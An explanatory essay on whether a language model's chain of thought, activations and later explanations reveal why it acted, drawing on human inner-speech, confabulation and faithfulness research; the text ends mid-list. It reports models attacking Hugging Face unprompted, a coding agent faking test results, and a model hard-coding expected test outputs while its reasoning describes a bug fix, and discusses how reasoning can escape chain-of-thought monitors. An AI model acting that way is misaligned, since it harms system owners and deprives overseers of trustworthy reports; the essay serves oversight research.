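# Reading a model's internal monologue: how far the reasoning behind an AI's behaviour can be extracted

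## What a language model writes and what it computes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, as do software agents that write code or operate websites with little supervision. Most leading models now write out reasoning before they answer. Users read this reasoning to check an answer, and developers monitor it for signs that an agent is about to do something unauthorised. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. According to the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened.

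All of this assumes that the reasoning text has something to do with why the model behaved as it did, which may well be true. But a model also does a lot of computation that never becomes text, and when asked to explain an answer, it can give an explanation that matches neither the reasoning text nor the computation. People have used "internal monologue", or a similar phrase, for the reasoning text, the computation and the explanation. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works.

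### One pass through the model

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The other part, a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each position separately.

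The standard picture of how the layers fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Write x₀ for the embedding, and aᵢ and mᵢ for what the attention and MLP parts of layer i add. After L layers the stream holds

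x_L = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one layer and one position. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A fifty-token sentence in a 96-layer model gives 4,800 such lists, counting one per layer at each position.

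Nobody can read these lists by eye, partly because there are so many of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the layers to match without changing the model's behaviour, so no single entry needs to stand for anything. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the MLP neurons in the layers below also outnumber the stream's entries by about a hundred to one, and all of them have to pass their results through it. The information in an activation is therefore packed together, and extracting any one item requires a tool.

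After the top layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The run from the bottom layer to the new token is called a forward pass. The software then adds the token to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

### How writing feeds the next pass

Each new pass can use the text so far and the activations from earlier positions, which the software keeps in a cache. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally states a restriction on the use of these activations. When a transformer computes layer ℓ at position t, it can draw on the state at an earlier position t′ and layer ℓ′ only if ℓ′ is lower than ℓ. For example, if a model computes an intermediate result at layer 60, only layers 61 and up can use it at later positions. To process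 that result through all the layers again, the model has to write it down as a token, which then becomes input to the first layer.

Each token fed back into the model carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, that is about 17 bits. The top-layer activation that produced the token contains thousands of numbers, but it is not passed to later steps.

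A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Every token of it becomes input to the passes that follow, so the result of one pass can feed the next. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on reasoning models, gives the example of a model looking for two numbers with sum 10 and product 21. The model tries 5 and 5, writes out that the product is 25, then tries 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the text, where later passes can use it. Early on, users got models to write chains of thought by telling them to think step by step. Developers now train models, which they call reasoning models, to do this at length, mostly by rewarding them for correct answers.

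*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the chain of thought to working memory. The paper argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text at some point, because information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through that text. This argument from the model's architecture is strong, but it has limits. It doesn't show that a person could understand the text, since a model could in principle give the tokens private meanings. For that, the paper relies on the tendency of models pretrained on human text to use words roughly as people do. The argument also doesn't show that all the relevant reasoning gets written down, so the part an overseer most wants to see could still stay in the activations.

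*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. For a standard transformer, this grows in proportion to L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the text and D the number of entries in an activation, so the number of layers matters most. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's openly available models, the paper calculates an upper bound of 11,662 steps at the maximum text length, and doubling that length would add only 20 more. Each step is tiny, on the scale of adding two numbers, so the figure does not mean thousands of humanlike inferences. It does leave room for opaque reasoning, meaning computation that affects the answer but is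 never written down, and a model needs no written chain of thought for a problem that fits inside a single pass.

The bound holds only as long as text is the only path from the model's top layers back to its bottom layers, and some newer designs add other paths. Wang and colleagues built a model that feeds the top-layer activation straight back to the bottom along with the new token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, warn that scaled-up versions of this design could increase the amount of unwritten serial computation by a large factor. A milder change is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Press reports in September 2026 said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. OpenAI has not confirmed the design, though its chief scientist put the depth of its current models within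 a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka explains that a looped model can still write a chain of thought and just does more computation before each token, so Kahn goes too far in describing looping as a process that yields no readable chain of thought.

### Three things called an internal monologue

"Internal monologue" most often means a model's chain of thought. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, an online bibliography, lists chain-of-thought papers under that name. In this sense the monologue is ordinary text, set apart only by its position. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that the model writes special marker tokens around its scratch work, and software sends the text between them to a separate stream. The model learns in training where to put this scratch work. Ronacher mentions older models that put their working into a command-line tool when reasoning was switched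 off.

A user can also ask the model why it gave its answer. The model generates this explanation in new forward passes after it has given the answer, continuing the text as it would any other. Those passes may not have access to the chain of thought that preceded the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* shows a conversation that keeps the questions and answers from one step to the next but drops the reasoning tokens. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable models, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly advises developers to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given its final answer. Anthropic's interface, by contrast, attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each response, which Anthropic's server can decrypt if the developer sends it back.

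A language model also computes activations, which are numbers. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a method for translating activations into sentences, that they "encode Claude's thoughts", much as neural activity does in a brain. "Monologue" is a very loose word for activations, because they contain no sentences and there are thousands of them for a short paragraph. Some tool has put into words anything in them that reads like inner speech.

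Researchers also use two simpler methods, probing and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations, such as whether the model is processing French or English. If a probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Unlike probing, this tests whether the direction influences behaviour, although adding too much of it can also put the model into states it would never reach by itself.

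A model's chain of thought, its later explanation of its answer and the computation that produced the answer can all differ. Suppose a user asks for 36 + 27 + 14. The model writes "36 plus 27 is 63, and 63 plus 14 is 77" in its chain of thought and answers 77. Asked how it got there, it writes that it added 36 and 14 to make 50, then added 27. Suppose also that its activations already encoded 77 before it wrote the first word of the chain. If the final answer came from that early result, neither the chain nor the explanation describes how the model computed it.

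All of these routes are valid arithmetic and end at 77, so checking the answer can't show which one the model used. Reading the transcript more closely doesn't help either. On another run, the activations might have held no trace of 77 until the model had written 63. In that case the written step would have helped produce the answer, but the transcript would be identical.

### What users get to see

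Most people who use the leading commercial models never see the chain of thought. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, the reasoning text that Claude's interface returns is a summary written by a different model from the one answering the question. The summary is off by default on many recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2. No setting returns the raw chain, and Claude may refuse requests to reveal its reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also hides raw reasoning tokens and supplies a summary only when a developer asks for one. According to Google's *Gemini thinking* documentation, its interface likewise outputs only a summary of the model's full thoughts. All three companies charge customers for the hidden tokens.

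OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it hides the raw text "for safety", and Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse. Kahn notes that obscuring the reasoning also has a commercial benefit, because it makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on the outputs. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to open the chains to everyone, but they think developers might then come under pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable, which could make it less informative.

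A summary of a model's reasoning adds another step at which information about why the model did something can be lost. One model writes the summary from another model's text, and a reader without the original cannot check it. Outside researchers who want the raw reasoning mostly use models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss. The companies can read the full text of their own models' reasoning.

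Of the three, the activations are the most likely to contain the causes of the model's behaviour, because the model computes every token it writes from them. But they also contain much else, and none of it is in words. The chain of thought is in words, and on a hard enough problem the model has to do part of its reasoning there, though on an easy one the chain of thought may contribute nothing to the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it, so at most it can be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the answer.

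## Inner speech in people and how far the comparison holds

People used the phrase "internal monologue" about themselves before language models existed. Psychologists call the experience inner speech. A person seems to speak silently, in their own voice and language, and knows that they are making no sound. *Inner speech and the body error theory* contrasts this with picturing a scene or having a thought without words. Research on people only partly supports the idea that overhearing someone's inner speech would reveal why they act as they do. That idea is what makes the comparison with a model's reasoning tempting.

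### Thinking with and without words

Young children often talk aloud to themselves without caring whether anyone understands. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought this private speech was a sign of immature thinking. According to *The Self Course*, his Soviet contemporary Lev Vygotsky instead believed that private speech, and later inner speech, helps people regulate their own behaviour. On his account, children learn to speak by talking with others, then use speech to direct themselves, and eventually do so silently, as inner speech.

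It is hard to measure how often adults talk to themselves in this way. *Pristine Inner Experience and Descriptive Experience Sampling* describes a method that the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed, called descriptive experience sampling. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random during an ordinary day, and they note what they were experiencing at the moment of each beep. They collect about six samples over three hours and discuss them with an interviewer within a day. The interviewer always begins by asking what, if anything, they were experiencing at that moment. Participants repeat the procedure on 4 to 10 days so that they get better at describing their experience.

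*Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), reports that this method finds inner speech in about 20–25% of samples. An earlier sampling study found it in about three quarters, and questionnaires also give higher figures. Hurlburt's group concluded that questionnaires inflate the frequency, but *Comparing incomparables* (Brinthaupt, Morin and Uttl, 2024) rejects that conclusion. Even by the high estimates, people have many moments without inner speech. *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* lists mental images, feelings and sensations among the other common contents of experience, along with what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, which is a definite thought without words or images.

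Some people say they have hardly any inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. The first group did worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhyme. They were no worse at switching between tasks, although psychologists had thought people did this partly by talking to themselves. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) make a broader case in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*. Some people who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. In healthy people, the brain's language areas are largely quiet during such tasks. This is good evidence that much reasoning does not need words, though people who have words may still use them to reason.

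### Decoding imagined words from the brain

Researchers can now pick up some inner speech directly. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, *Cell*, 2025) describes a study of four people whose speech had been badly damaged or destroyed by a stroke or the motor neurone disease ALS. Surgeons had implanted small grids of 64 electrodes in each person's motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The aim was to help people with paralysis communicate without the tiring effort of trying to speak, which existing implants require.

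The team began with seven short words, which participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read. Each word produced a similar pattern of activity in all of these conditions, and the pattern for imagined speech looked like a weaker version of the one for attempted speech. For participant T12, a simple classifier identified 72.6% of the words in one imagining condition and 97.9% when she tried to say them aloud, compared with 14.3% expected by chance.

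Three participants then imagined whole sentences, at their own pace, while software decoded them in real time. When the software had to choose among 50 words, it got 14%, 24% and 33% of the words wrong for the three participants. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two participants tried, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. This is a big advance on an earlier study, *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, which tested two participants on eight items and had a real-time accuracy of 79% for one and 23% for the other.

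In all these tests, participants followed on-screen instructions about what to imagine. To test whether they could also detect unprompted inner speech, Kunz and colleagues had T12 memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. Using electrodes in a speech area, they could decode each direction while she waited to move, presumably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The signal was absent when she had to remember only one arrow, or when she memorised the same kind of movements as a line drawing. In another task, two participants counted shapes in a grid, and the numbers the software decoded tended to rise as they counted.

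The team also tested free thought by asking participants to think about, for example, a favourite quotation from a film. The software produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of its sentences were gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish the sentences because they could not tell whether they represented what the participants had been thinking.

The study therefore decoded words that people were trying to say or imagined saying, not their motives. The researchers scored the software by comparing its output with the sentence on the screen, and they did not test whether the decoded words explained a decision.

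### How people misreport their own causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case that people can't be relied on to know the causes of their own behaviour. If they are right, asking people why they acted can't replace a decoder. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

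In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

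People also reported influences that were not there. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same. Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people answer such questions from a general theory of which causes are plausible, and that outsiders give the same answers because they share that theory. On this view, people are right about what caused their responses when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

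Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they feel, as *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out. Their evidence was about people's reports of why they thought or acted as they did, so it does not undermine Hurlburt's beeper studies, which ask people only what was in their minds.

A common objection to the stocking study is that a pattern across a group does not prove that any particular shopper was wrong. Suppose a pair looked brighter to one shopper because it was on the right, and she picked it because it looked brightest. *Stranger than Fiction* uses a case like this to argue that she would be wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some other factor might often have mattered more than the one they varied. *Telling Just What We Know*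 (2025) argues that introspection is about the process of deciding, and that critics have wrongly tested it on what caused that process. These objections fairly limit what the study shows about introspection, but asking the shoppers still won't reveal why the right-hand pair sold best.

To answer the objection about individuals, an experimenter has to know the cause in a single case. Studies of split-brain patients come close. In these patients, surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. An image shown on the left side of the visual field then reaches only the right hemisphere, which in most people cannot speak. Michael Gazzaniga, who ran many of the experiments, describes one in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). The patient's right hemisphere saw a snow scene and the left saw a bird's foot. With the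 left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, the patient pointed to a picture of a shovel. Gazzaniga asked why. The left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had not seen the snow but could see a chicken among the pictures, and the patient said the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts a similar case. Researchers showed the words "stand up" to the right hemisphere of a patient known as P.S., and he stood. Asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that is made up to fit rather than based on the facts it is supposed to report. Gazzaniga and LeDoux attributed it to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which makes sense of whatever the body does. The patients were few and their brains unusual, and Gazzaniga warned that his first three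 cases were atypical in how much language the right hemisphere had. *Visual integration across fixation* adds that such patients can often report where something appeared anywhere in the visual field, so the separation is not complete. The cases show that a system with no access to the cause can produce a fluent explanation, but not that this is usual in an intact brain.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 ordinary people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26% when later reports were counted. Independent raters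 found that explanations of swapped choices were as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real ones. Some referred to features that only the rejected face had. A participant who chose a blonde woman and then says the dark hair appealed to them can't be describing the reason for their choice. The experiment thus seemed to show that particular individuals were confabulating, which the stocking study could not show.

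*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to doubt part of this. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and eight of each person's choices were swapped. They pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been swapped, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at these unreported swaps, a sign of surprise. Many of those who kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. The original study used a convincing card trick and fewer swaps, so these results do not show that Johansson's participants noticed at the same rate.

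But noticing the swap did not stop people from making up reasons. Of the ten participants who never reported a swap, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they had not chosen. If they knew the picture was wrong, they were playing along rather than confabulating, but the result is the same for a listener who has only the explanation to go on.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that people do have some insight into their choices. Across five studies with 1,144 people, participants made 100 choices between two options, such as homes to rent that differed in nine features, including size and traffic noise. They then stated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers estimated the same weights from their choices. The correlation between a person's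 stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. When asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

Participants might have worked out their weights by watching what they chose. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The participants were still more accurate, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This counts against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that even correct reports come from general theories. It suggests some genuine introspection, meaning a report caused by one's own state that an outside observer could not match. But the participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, and every feature was labelled in front of them. Nobody tested whether they would have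 noticed an influence like the position of the stockings.

### Four premises behind the comparison

The idea that reading an internal monologue would explain behaviour rests on four premises:

1. There is a language-like stream inside the person or model.
2. It is not composed for an audience.
3. It drives behaviour.
4. Decoding it recovers the decision drivers, that is, the factors whose change would have changed what the person or model did.

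Most people have a language-like stream of thought some of the time. Hurlburt's samples suggest that it comes and goes, and that some people barely have one. A model that writes a chain of thought trivially has such a stream, because the chain is text, but its activations are only numbers. Anyone comparing a model's monologue to inner speech therefore has to specify whether they mean the text or the activations. If they cite the text as evidence of a monologue, they can't then assume that the activations contain a more candid version of it.

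It is easier to tell whether people compose their inner monologue for an audience than whether models do. Nobody else normally hears a person's inner speech, and Kunz and colleagues found a separate signal in motor cortex that distinguishes words a person is trying to say from words they only imagine. But a person's explanation to an interviewer does have an audience, and Grassi's participants show how much difference that can make. A model's reasoning is arguably private if developers neither show it to users nor grade it. But the model learned its language from text that people wrote for each other, and developers who reward reasoning for looking good give it an audience.

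Inner speech can plausibly drive behaviour when someone rehearses a phone number or does a sum in their head. Yet T12 could also do the arrow task without words. When the researchers asked her to use a purely visual strategy, she remembered every sequence. The case that models need their chain of thought is stronger, because Korbak and colleagues' argument from the architecture has no known equivalent for inner speech. That argument covers only long problems, though, so researchers still have to test whether a particular chain of thought contributed to a particular answer.

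The last premise fails for people even if one grants the other three. A perfect decoder attached to one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might pick up "this pair feels softer" without error. Anyone who wanted to know why the right-hand stockings were so popular would still have to rearrange them. Lowering the decoder's error rate from 26% would reveal nothing about the effect of position, because the shopper was not thinking about position. Morris's results suggest that a decoder would do much better with somebody who was consciously weighing rent against traffic noise.

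Developers who can see a model's raw chain of thought can read it without decoding, so in a sense they already have the perfect decoder. The shopper's problem remains, because a reader will miss the cause if the order of the options affects the model's choice but the model writes only about quality. The activations must carry whatever effect the order had, but turning them into a sentence is a separate step that can introduce its own errors.

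### What is easier and harder with a model

Measurement is much easier in a model than in a brain. Kunz and colleagues recorded from a few hundred electrodes at most, in a brain with tens of billions of neurons, while someone who has a model's weights can record every activation. Brain signals also drift during a session, whereas a model's weights stay the same between runs. Because of this drift, the team had to mix attempted and imagined trials together before it could compare their average activity.

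Researchers can also repeat a model's decision. A shopper who has picked the stockings on the right can't choose again as if seeing them for the first time, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare choices across a group. A model can answer the same question a thousand times, with the options in every order and no memory of earlier runs. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one factor and measures whether the behaviour changes. It answers the objection that a group pattern doesn't show what influenced any one individual. Researchers can also edit the model's activations during a run, as in steering. The closest equivalent in people is electrically stimulating a patient's brain during surgery. Outsiders who can use a model only through a company's interface can repeat its runs but can't record or edit its activations.

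Models are harder to interpret than people. Kunz and colleagues knew which sentence a participant was supposed to be imagining, and T12 could tell them that she was confident in switching between words and pictures. Like her, they also had a human body and upbringing. When a man says that he needed to stretch, a listener knows what that feels like and when people do it. A language model can write the same sentence, but it has no muscles, so the listener's knowledge of stretching doesn't help work out which state of the model, if any, the words refer to.

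This common background helps people guess how others make decisions. Observers in Morris's study of homes guessed other people's weights with an average correlation of about 0.63, without any access to their thoughts. But it can also make a wrong explanation convincing. The students who had never read the passage about the crib agreed with those who had, and both were wrong. A language model has learned from human writing what reasons people usually give, so it can produce an explanation that sounds right to a human reader whether or not anything like it happened inside the model.

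## The difference between a stated reason and a cause

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that being the reason they did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of someone who hoovers the house early in the morning both because they won't have time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. But the person could know both things and hoover only to annoy the neighbour. If the neighbour complained, the person could truthfully reply that they have no time later, which is a good reason to hoover but not why they did it.

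Davidson thought that a reason for acting consists of a desire, or some similar attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it. He argued that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says Davidson's main argument was that nobody had a better account of the "because" in "she did it because of that". *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* replies that Davidson's opponents can also explain why someone acted on one reason and not another, by saying that the first was motivationally stronger. Whoever is right, showing that a person had a good reason for an action does not show that they acted on that reason.

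Finding the right cause may not be enough either. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go by accident. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not choose to. A good explanation therefore also has to identify how the cause led to the action.

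Some causes are not reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because he is jealous, but he thinks her supposed infidelity justifies killing her. Similarly, the position of the stockings influenced which pair Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers chose, though the shoppers did not think that being on the right was a reason to choose a pair. A user who asks a model why it gave an answer could want to know what supports the answer or what produced it, and only the second question is about decision drivers.

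### Valid reasoning that did not produce the answer

A chain of thought can support an answer without having produced it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that 5² + 12² = 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. Every step is correct, but this triangle is very common in textbooks, and the model may have memorised the answer. If it would have answered 30 cm whatever it wrote first, the written steps show that the answer is right but not why the model gave it.

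The climber also has an equivalent in language models. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once they could produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. The extra tokens gave the models more computation. A well-written argument might sometimes help for the same reason. If so, the chain of thought would be a cause of the answer, but its content would not.

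In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning that led to the model's output. They are most worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction.

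They argue that people can't assess an explanation's faithfulness by reading it and judging how good it is. Anyone who could do that would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with one written by a human expert doesn't help either, because the expert knows how to solve the problem but not how the model solved it.

An explanation can also be useful without showing what caused the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words in the input whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the words more convincing, so they would trust the model more often when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

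Researchers often ignore this distinction. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the main method or a safety argument depended on the chain of thought faithfully describing the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

An explanation is unlikely to be perfectly faithful, because it is shorter than the computation it describes and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the computation. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, rather than whether it is perfectly faithful. This seems right, but it requires a way to measure faithfulness.

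### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Causal relevance applies to individual steps. If someone replaces "the third side is 13 cm" with the opposite claim and the model still answers 30, that step is causally irrelevant.

Causal dependence means that the conclusion must depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt about the triangle also contains the false statement that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model might work through Pythagoras's theorem as before, then copy the 32 into its last step and give that as its answer. The answer would then come from the prompt, even though the model wrote out the theorem.

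Completeness requires the explanation to mention everything that was critical to the answer, which in this case includes the false statement. Barez and colleagues accept a simplified account that leaves out some of the model's internal computations, as long as it gets the important causes right.

Soundness means that the reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law. The paper says soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then calls all four requirements jointly necessary. It makes more sense to leave soundness out of the definition, because a model that makes an arithmetic mistake, writes it down and gives the resulting wrong answer has described its reasoning faithfully.

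Unsound reasoning can still be a useful warning sign. In another version of the triangle example, the model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the next step without comment and gets the right answer. Following the written steps would have given the wrong answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside them.

### Routes from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem in terms of two routes. Information can flow from the prompt P to the chain of thought C and from there to the answer A, or it can go directly from P to A. A chain of thought is faithful, on their account, if the information that matters for the answer takes the first route. They give three conditions:

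- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C.

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the chain of thought. It is zero if the chain settles the answer. I(P; A | C) is how much of that remaining uncertainty the prompt would remove:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

If this value is well above zero, the prompt contains information about the answer that is missing from the chain, so the model may be getting the answer directly from the prompt.

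Jia and colleagues call the three conditions logically independent. For example, a chain can predict the answer without causing it, or help cause it while omitting something important from the prompt. But the first two conditions are more closely related than this suggests. The formula implies that I(P; A | C) can't be larger than H(A | C), so any chain that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is complete.

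This matters for the triangle problem with the false statement in its prompt. A chain of thought that ends with "= 32 cm" settles the answer, so it meets the first two conditions. If the model then takes its answer from that line, the chain meets the third as well. A reader of the chain still wouldn't learn where the 32 came from. The three conditions are good at detecting information that bypasses the chain of thought, but they can miss an influence on the chain that the model never mentions. Barez and colleagues' version of completeness would detect such an influence.

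Necessity is the one condition that nobody can check by reading transcripts. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, demonstrate this with very small models that do arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model writes 18 − 19 and then 96. To find out whether it computed 96 from the middle step or directly from the question, they replace the 18 with a random number. If they change it to 30, a model that uses the written step will answer 11, while one that skips it will still answer 96. Models trained on clean examples learned to use the step, but they learned to skip it when too many of the training examples had a wrong middle step.

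Large models are harder to test. One of Jia and colleagues' measures of necessity blocks the model's access to its chain of thought while it answers, and records how much the probabilities of different answers shift. They tried it on questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B's chain of thought mentioned the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so the measure should have ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but it ranked it as less faithful. Another measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token, ranked the two models correctly.

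A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, finds that this problem is general. Tests of faithfulness reach different conclusions because they rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness. A claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" means little unless it specifies the test.

### Monitoring without a full explanation

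Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell properties of a model's behaviour from the available evidence, such as its chain of thought. Overseers need this, but they can often manage without a faithful explanation. Suppose a coding agent writes that it will fake the test results because the deadline is close. Even if the stated reason is wrong and the deadline has no effect on what the agent does, the overseer still learns that the agent is about to fake the results.

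Barez and colleagues accept that monitoring can work in this way as long as the chain of thought reveals something about the model's bad intentions, even if it doesn't reveal everything that led to them. Conversely, an explanation could be faithful but useless to a monitor that can't follow it.

But a monitor can only catch what the model writes down. Jia and colleagues built one of their experiments around a case in which a model, asked to repair some code, instead returns a table of the outputs that the visible tests expect, while its chain of thought describes an ordinary bug fix. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore reassuring only if there is evidence that models usually mention such behaviour.

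### A counterfactual test with numbers

Since nobody can look up the true causes of a model's answer, researchers often test whether an explanation makes the model more predictable. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. A person sees a question, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts what the model would answer to a different question. A good explanation is precise, meaning it leads to correct predictions, and general, meaning it also reveals how the model handles questions the person hasn't seen. If the explanation gives no basis for a prediction, the new question counts as unsimulatable.

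People can sometimes predict the answer without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) controls for this by having the predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it, and counting only the improvement. Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlighting would probably fail this test, because it contains no information about what the model would do if the question changed.

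Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, put this idea into practice on a large scale. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in ordinary use and runs experiments to find out what causes it. In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

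The function takes a random fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the first input, rounds down and adds the second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, it produces whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said that they would range from 2 to 9. CHIVE investigates such cases in four steps:

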